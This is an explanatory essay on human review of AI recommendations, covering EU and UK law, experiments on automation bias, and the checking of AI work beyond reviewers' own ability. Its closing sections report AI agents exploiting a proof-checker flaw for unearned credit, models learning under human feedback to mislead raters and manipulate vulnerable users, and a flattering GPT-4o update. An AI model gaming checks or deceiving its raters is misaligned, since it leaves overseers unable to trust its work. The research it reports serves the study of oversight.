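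In Kentucky and at ICE, where the report had a large effect, it told people what to do. In Douglas County and at the university, it gave a score and left people to work out what followed from it. That difference may be decisive, but the settings differed in other ways as well. Kentucky's judges decided in a few minutes by phone and ICE officers answered to supervisors, while the caseworkers deliberated as a team and the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to read. It is nevertheless clear that authority to reject a report does not reveal how much influence the report has. The people in all four settings had some version of it. (Whether their overrides were right is a separate matter.)

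### How the law tests for human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, can give her side of the case and can contest the decision.

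The word "solely" means that Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. An organisation therefore has a reason to put a reviewer at the end of an automated process, whether or not she does anything useful. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidelines that require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

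Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation and consider other factors. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes part of this test law by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

Courts have applied the test to workplaces. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed for suspected fraud, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. Uber had a rule and a team of reviewers, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal found that it had not shown that what the reviewers actually did was much more than symbolic.

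A reviewer can pass these tests by influencing the result, however much the report influences the reviewer. Kentucky's judges would pass easily because they knew the facts and often departed from the recommendation, even though it changed many of their decisions. Regulators may be right to allow this influence, since a reviewer should sometimes give an accurate report heavy weight. But a person whose bail or loan depends on a recommendation may wrongly conclude from the phrase "meaningful human involvement" that the recommendation made little difference.

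In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice came closer to addressing how much weight an automated report carries, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and maintained that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

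The Court's reasoning was partly practical. A bank cannot explain a score that it did not calculate, and if the agency's scoring did not count as a decision, the agency would not owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The ruling ensures that she can ask at least one of the two companies. But it does not specify how strongly a bank must rely on the score for the scoring to count as a decision, and it makes the agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not know.

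American courts have asked how the report affected the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected that he could not examine how a company had calculated the COMPAS risk score that the judge used in sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but he had already seen it, and no one could rerun the case without it to check.

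The existing text of Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. An early draft of the member states' response appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

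### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

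These provisions protect the reviewer's authority and are meant to improve her judgement, but they don't require her to judge first or limit how much weight she gives the output. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little on its own, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial did much worse with flawed advice despite their training. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

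Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk. These include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and the courts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

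A system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although Legal 500 notes that separate terms cover systems for public authorities. A private clinic that buys a mammography tool in 2026 and keeps it unchanged may therefore never benefit from Article 14. The 2026 law also relaxed an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

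### Who answers for a mistake

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them ask people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer complaints that a tool is inaccurate or unfair by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without having to fix the tool or ask whether the government should use it at all.

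In *Loomis*, the court accepted a secret method partly because judges remained free to disagree with its results. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of score hardly swayed admissions officers, which does not show that the officers were checking the scores. They cite Green to warn against treating their finding as an endorsement of human review.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to examine and reject the proposal. Requiring this of ICE would have been sensible, because its software change altered detention policy without public debate.

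A defender of oversight rules can reply that reviewers sometimes catch errors that nobody else does. In the two and a half years before Allegheny County corrected the fault, its hotline workers investigated many families whose scores were too low. Green's proposal would allow such reviewers if the agency could show that they were effective. A harder problem is that good evidence may not exist before a tool is in use, and selective labels can make it scarce even afterwards. If agencies had to wait for it, decisions would stay with unaided judges and officials, who may be worse than the tool. A limited trial with an independent evaluation would be a reasonable compromise, but it would have to test the staff as well as the algorithm.

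In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, often takes the blame for its failures, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many people blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them.

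A reviewer who has three minutes, a target to meet and no way to check the recommendation independently is in a similar position. Her signature shows that a human made the decision, and it is the easiest thing to find if the decision is wrong. By Elish's argument, someone given authority without the means to use it is not responsible in any sense that justifies blame.

Sometimes the reviewer is at fault. The Beck experiment showed the correct figures on the same screen as the AI's, so people who missed a mistyped digit could have caught it. Skitka and her colleagues found in their flight simulator that accountability can improve review, so removing all blame might make reviewers careless. Blame is fair to the extent that the reviewer could have found the error with the time, information and skill she had. Employers control much of that and should share the responsibility when they fail to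 provide it.

Albright's explanation seems to contradict Elish's. In Kentucky, the recommendation shielded judges from blame, while Elish expects the human to shield the system from it. Both can be right, because how much blame a reviewer faces depends on what she did. Albright quotes reports that judges in New York told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, by contrast, after a defendant killed someone, the district attorney faced calls for his removal over the man's low bail, which was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

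Reviewers who expect more blame for wrongly overriding a report than for wrongly following it have a reason to defer even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a recommendation is mistaken. She expects 10 units of blame if she wrongly overrides it, but only 5 if she wrongly follows it. Her expected blame is 4 units (0.4 × 10) for overriding and 3 (0.6 × 5) for following, so she protects herself by accepting a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong. An employer that wants honest review has to treat the two mistakes alike, or at least according to the harm they do.

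The law can also place responsibility beyond the reviewer, on the maker of the AI. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because of a defective diagnostic tool may be able to claim under it, but someone denied a loan because of a faulty score could not, since the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

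## Whether explanations and review procedures help

An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more errors can change what they see, when they see it, or how it organises their work. Some changes give reviewers an independent check. Others help them use evidence they already have, or only change how often they agree with the AI. Rejecting more recommendations isn't an improvement in itself, because a more suspicious reviewer also rejects more correct ones.

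### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Many AI tools come with explanations, which most often show the facts, words or parts of an image that most influenced the output. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it only says that there is, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

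A reviewer can check an AI's proposed path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that path fails, but another may exist. A small change to the question can make this check insufficient. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit does little to help the reviewer verify the answer, because she would still have to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to all three would help.

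When people can verify the answer, even a bad AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so she gets 82 per cent right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld also compare 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known.

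Reviewers cannot verify most AI recommendations from the explanations that come with them. For example, a list of the factors behind a bail score cannot show whether a defendant will come to court. Fok and Weld point out that an AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so its explanation gives the reviewer no cause for doubt. It may also be right for a bad reason, which can lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer. Such explanations help mainly when they reveal an obvious flaw, such as a lung-cancer tool basing its diagnosis on something outside the lung.

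An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues fits this account. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy was 61.7 per cent with advice from a systematically biased AI and 63.9 per cent when the same advice came with explanations. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, are more hopeful. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a transparent AI system recommends another. She sees that the system relied partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and changes her mind when she learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a disease she had overlooked. With an opaque system, she would have to either keep to her own judgement, which is probably worse, or act against it without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim et al. add that an explanation can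 help experienced staff put a hunch into words.

The doctor in this example changes her mind because of what she finds when she investigates. She learns from the explanation where to look, which makes checking easier, so the case is compatible with Fok and Weld's view. But this works only if she has time, somewhere to look, and an explanation that includes something she can investigate. Lim and colleagues discuss an objection from Muralidharan and colleagues, who describe a patient for whom an AI recommends palliative care partly because he likes badminton. Nobody can tell whether badminton stands for something medically relevant or reflects a quirk in the data. Lim and colleagues reply that better design and training can reduce such problems, and they claim only that transparency is one advantage to weigh against others, such as accuracy.

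Lim and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld about whether an explanation has to describe how the system actually reached its answer. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision, since a valid path through a maze is valid however the AI found it. Lim and colleagues compare an AI that writes a justification for any conclusion to a skilled rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the origin of the reasons matters mainly when a reviewer can't test them, and a persuasive justification could then lead her into a mistake.

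### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Language models can write out their reasoning, which might give a doctor something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on whether the model's explanation was correct.

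| What radiologists saw | Model's first answer right | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

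Only step-by-step reasoning produced a gain that was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their results for wrong answers offer little support for this, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with full reasoning as with almost none. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94 per cent) than when it was right (91 per cent). These percentages come from different cases, but one would expect the opposite pattern if radiologists were checking the reasoning.

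Some of the gain probably came from better answers, since the model was right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning group kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for this. But among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

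The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists could have improved just by agreeing with it more. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept right answers, but it did not clearly make them better at catching wrong ones. The list of five diagnoses made wrong answers much more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing from it.

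### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI, usually by requiring them to record their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance on AI advice more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when its design helped them perform better. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from cognitive forcing.

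A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's recommendation keeps her own answer and can tell when the AI disagrees with it, but she gains no new evidence.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the procedure with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. An answer was correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence was a sign of low engagement.

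Half of the recommendations were misleading. Trainees who judged first answered 53.5 per cent of those cases correctly, while those who saw the advice first answered 37.3 per cent correctly. They were also less likely to copy both the misleading plan and its reason (26 per cent against 47 per cent). When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2 and 66.2 per cent). On the misleading cases, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group who had no AI, so the procedure protected them from bad advice but did not make them better than they would have been alone.

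The value of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong. At face value, these figures suggest that judging first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is misleading and lowers it by 1 point when the advice is good. It would then raise accuracy overall if the AI was right less than about 94 per cent of the time (16.2 ÷ 17.2). This threshold is very uncertain because the true loss could be zero or several points.

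Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such benefit. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. But in the study it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the sound and the picture meant to show it came from different recordings.

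Half of the physicians recorded their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where the AI was always wrong and physicians could be right only by overriding it. In that last block, those who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others 65 per cent. With only 24 people in each group, this gap doesn't establish that judging first did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. The initial verdicts remained about as accurate as at the start, so some physicians must have abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

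Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Anyone who understood what was happening in the last block could have got every answer right by reversing the AI's verdict.

### Why the teachers benefited and the physicians did not

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own first verdicts fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those verdicts were no less accurate.

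In any single case, deferring was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time on her own and the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. Before she gives her view, the odds that the AI is right are 24 to 1. She is right three times as often as she is wrong, so her disagreement cuts those odds to 8 to 1.

A run of disagreements is much stronger evidence, as in the earlier example of an AI that breaks down. If her errors and the AI's were independent, she would disagree with a working AI on about three recordings in a block of ten, and on seven or eight if the AI was always wrong. With a working AI, seven or more disagreements would occur in fewer than one block in 100. But the physicians judged one recording at a time, and the procedure didn't give them a running count of disagreements.

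The trainee teachers could also reread the scenario and compare it with the reason the AI gave for its advice. A physician who sees the word "abnormal" can only listen to the same heartbeat again. Judging first probably helps most when the reviewer can investigate a disagreement, as Lebovitz's chest radiologists did when they scrolled through neighbouring slices of a scan. This explanation needs a direct test, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the participants' training and how the AI's errors appeared.

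The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions can also affect the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

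When doctors gave their opinion first, they entered it into the system before the AI answered. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. A better design would hide the doctor's answer from the AI until it had produced its own.

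The trial also gives some evidence on AI as a second opinion. The doctors who assessed the cases before consulting the AI scored 75 per cent using conventional resources. After they consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Warning signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for the problem seen in their earlier Pakistani trial, where trained physicians did much worse with flawed advice. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

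Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw signals of ChatGPT's accuracy alongside its recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than a control group that saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals were ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

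The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The heart sound study gives some reason to worry about benchmark figures, since a high one may make doctors distrust their own judgement. The traffic light at least distinguishes one case from another, but it does not prove that a recommendation is correct, because the physician has to rely on three more models that may make the same mistakes as the first. The three models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that models make on their own.

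A warning is less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 92 per cent of red lights mark a real error, but the figure falls to 39 per cent if only 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong. At that lower error rate, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation with a red light would reject more right ones than wrong ones. She would do better to examine those cases more closely.

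### Testing and supporting the reviewer

Employers can also change the conditions in which people review, although there is less evidence for most of these measures. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the recommendations and measuring what share reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors help employers find out whether reviews are useful, but they don't give reviewers a way to check real cases.

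A hospital could test its radiologists on old mammograms for which a biopsy or years of follow-up has settled the answer. The test should include both right and wrong AI recommendations, because reviewers can reject right ones as well as accept wrong ones. If a radiologist rejects 24 of 40 planted errors and 4 of 100 right recommendations, she is 15 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. By the earlier break-even rule, her overrides improve accuracy only if the odds that the AI is right are below 15 to 1, which means it is right less than about 94 per cent of the time.

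With only 40 planted errors, the radiologist's true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 45 to 75 per cent, so the hospital would learn more by pooling results from many radiologists. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real errors and be about as rare, since people find frequent targets more easily. Someone has to remove any planted errors she misses before they affect a patient.

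Auditing cases in which the reviewer and the AI agree could uncover mistakes that they share. Kempt and Nagel's rule misses these mistakes because it calls for another doctor only when the physician and the AI disagree. An auditor could take a random sample of agreements and ask someone who has seen neither answer to examine each case, ideally with a conclusive test. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer and the AI were both wrong in 10 of their 770 agreements if their errors were independent, and in 30 of 810 if they partly shared errors. An audit of 500 agreements would therefore find about 6 errors if they were independent and about 19 if they were partly shared. Selective labels rule out such an audit for detained defendants, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

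Researchers do not yet seem to have run trials of planted errors, audits of agreements, Kempt and Nagel's rule or caseload limits with people who review AI recommendations. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that time pressure and high workload make over-reliance more likely, which is a good reason to try caseload limits but doesn't show how low they should be. More time would probably help the hurried breast radiologists more than the bone-age radiologists, who had little else to examine. Limits also reduce the savings that lead organisations to buy AI tools, and AHRQ notes that clinicians may review AI output less carefully because they want those savings.

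### Dividing the work

Another option is to stop asking people to review every recommendation. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose separate roles for radiologists and AI. In one arrangement, the AI prepares the patient's background from medical records, and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist reads the scan, and then the AI drafts the report. A hospital could also divide the cases, so that the AI clears normal scans by itself and radiologists see the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol think merging the two roles can lead radiologists to neglect the AI or defer to it too much, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

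Dividing the cases could work well in the earlier example of a tool that reads ordinary scans better than unusual ones. If the tool alone reads the 900 ordinary scans and the radiologist alone reads the 100 unusual ones, they get 971 right (891 + 80). She got the same total by reviewing every scan and overriding the tool only on unusual ones, but here she reads a tenth as many. Sorting the scans is the hard part. If the tool keeps 20 unusual scans by mistake, the total falls only to 967, but no person reads those 20 scans.

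Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results. Lång and colleagues (2023) have already tested a cautious version in a Swedish breast-screening trial, using an AI's risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings than with ordinary double reading and found at least as many cancers. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not show whether an AI could safely clear scans alone.

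According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in JAMA that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. They expect human correction to make such systems worse.

The heart sound study partly supports both sides. In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, but physicians using it were right only 81 per cent of the time. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the physicians were still right 58 per cent of the time. For an AI that performed as it did in the first block on most cases and failed on all the rest, human review would raise overall accuracy only if the second group made up more than about 13 per cent of cases. Below that, physicians would lose more accuracy by overriding the AI when it worked than they would gain by correcting it when it failed.

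Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians to notice when an AI fails, because they can monitor results across many patients. A hospital that lets an AI clear scans alone needs that monitoring from the first day, because no radiologist will notice if the tool stops finding cancers.

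## Judging AI work beyond the reviewer's own ability

Physicians can classify heart sounds and radiologists can read scans without AI, so they have a practical understanding of the task they are reviewing. But AI now also does work that its reviewers could not do. A manager may receive a program she could not have written, and a mathematician may receive a proof that none of her colleagues could have found. These reviewers can't use experience of the task to work out the right answer, so their ability to judge the work depends heavily on how hard it is to check the answer in some other way.

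### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, like the path through Fok and Weld's maze. Computer-checked proofs are another example. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In November 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as the blogger thezvi mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hardly anyone could have found the proof, but reviewers can accept it without trusting Claude because a program can check it.

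A recovered number can be just as easy to check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found the origin of some unexplained "seed" numbers behind widely used American cryptography standards. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Anyone can check this by running the generator from the same starting point and comparing the output. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

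A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but the reviewer still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. That takes knowledge of the field, though far less than finding the proof would. The checker also has to work properly. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of Google's AI agents exploited a flaw in a proof checker to get credit for problems they had not solved.

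Reviewers can check many results only if the developer releases the right material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent came with the execution records or the starting values for random choices that someone would need to reproduce a run. A reviewer with only the code might rerun an experiment, get a weaker result, and be unable to tell whether the published one was typical or the best of fifty attempts.

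### Why a conference wants authors to explain their proofs

Someone can accept a proof without understanding why it works. In 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, studied the proof closely with the help of GPT-6 Astra. Moshkovitz then gave talks explaining it to other researchers. She and her colleagues are leading experts on the subject, but they had to learn the proof after it already existed.

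The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to papers written with AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The conference expects such authors to struggle with basic questions from the audience. It therefore requires a video of an author explaining the paper, and it publishes every submission with the authors' names. Each author may submit at most five papers.

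STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute talk on the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties in the proof. AI may help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video mainly tests the author, because fluency and nerves can affect an explanation whether or not the proof is correct. Until recently, a hard theorem was good evidence that its author understood the subject, because nobody else could have proved it. AI has weakened that evidence, and the video is an attempt to replace it. The video also gives reviewers someone who can answer questions about the work, which Koskinen thinks scientists need when they rely on results they cannot check. STOC describes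 the rules as experiments and will not tell authors which papers it has accepted until February 2027.

A large online archive of research papers relies on author responsibility alone. Maruccia (2026) reports that under its updated code of conduct, authors answer for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Moderators can ban someone for a year if a paper contains clear signs that nobody checked the AI's text, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. This should catch careless authors, but a polished paper with a false conclusion contains no such signs.

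### Work that only judgement can assess

No proof checker can determine whether a research proposal is good. An organisation could fund the project and see what happens, but that takes months, and it would not learn how the proposals it rejected would have turned out, which is the problem of selective labels. Strategies and long reports are similarly hard to judge. A reviewer can check every sum and reference in a report and still not know whether it omits the most important consideration.

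Experts may not agree on the answer either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Researchers who disagreed discussed their scores and could then revise them. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, with the better one in each pair labelled. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

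The 77 per cent figure is high for this kind of work because the test includes only pairs on which agreement was likely. Without the discussions and a filter for judgements that researchers felt strongly about, the labels matched other researchers' opinions only 53 per cent of the time. A manager who asks one expert to approve an ordinary AI proposal may therefore get an answer that the next expert would reverse. More time might help, as one commenter in a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

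The best model in the original study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, so on this measure AI was still worse than the people who would review it. However, the measure could not show that a model had become better than them, because a model would lose marks wherever it noticed something the researchers had missed. Baig and colleagues accept that human judgement has to serve as the standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

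*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether AI agents propose the research that human scientists later choose to do. A proposal that matches no later paper might still be valuable, so experts also judged proposals without knowing whether they came from a person or an AI. The experts rated the AI proposals that matched no later work as less feasible and less likely to succeed than comparable human papers. This is some evidence that scientists had not overlooked good ideas, but this evidence also depends on what human experts recognise as promising.

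### Approval as a training signal

Mistaken approvals do more damage when developers use them to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs they would rate highly. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model can earn higher ratings by becoming more convincing.

Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that raters approve, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

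approval rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Suppose the model is right 60 per cent of the time, and raters approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70 per cent. If its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, approval rises to 75 per cent. If its accuracy instead stays the same but its wrong answers become more persuasive, so that raters approve 65 per cent of them, approval rises to 80 per cent. Training for approval would therefore favour more persuasive wrong answers over the gain in accuracy, even though no developer asked for this.

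Persuasive errors also weaken the model's incentive to be right. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds *r* − *w* points of approval, where *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve. That is half a point at first but only a quarter of a point once *w* reaches 65 per cent. If raters could verify every answer, *w* would be zero and the model could gain nothing from persuasion. That is why developers prefer to train models on checked proofs and tested programs where they can.

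*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training a model on human feedback can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew which answers were right. After this training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

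The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and more of them passed the simple tests people ran. Wen and colleagues used a standard training method and did not deliberately reward deception. Their raters were short of time and would presumably have caught more errors with more of it, but the same is true of many reviewers who approve AI work in ordinary jobs.

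In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users and found that models can also learn whom to mislead. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

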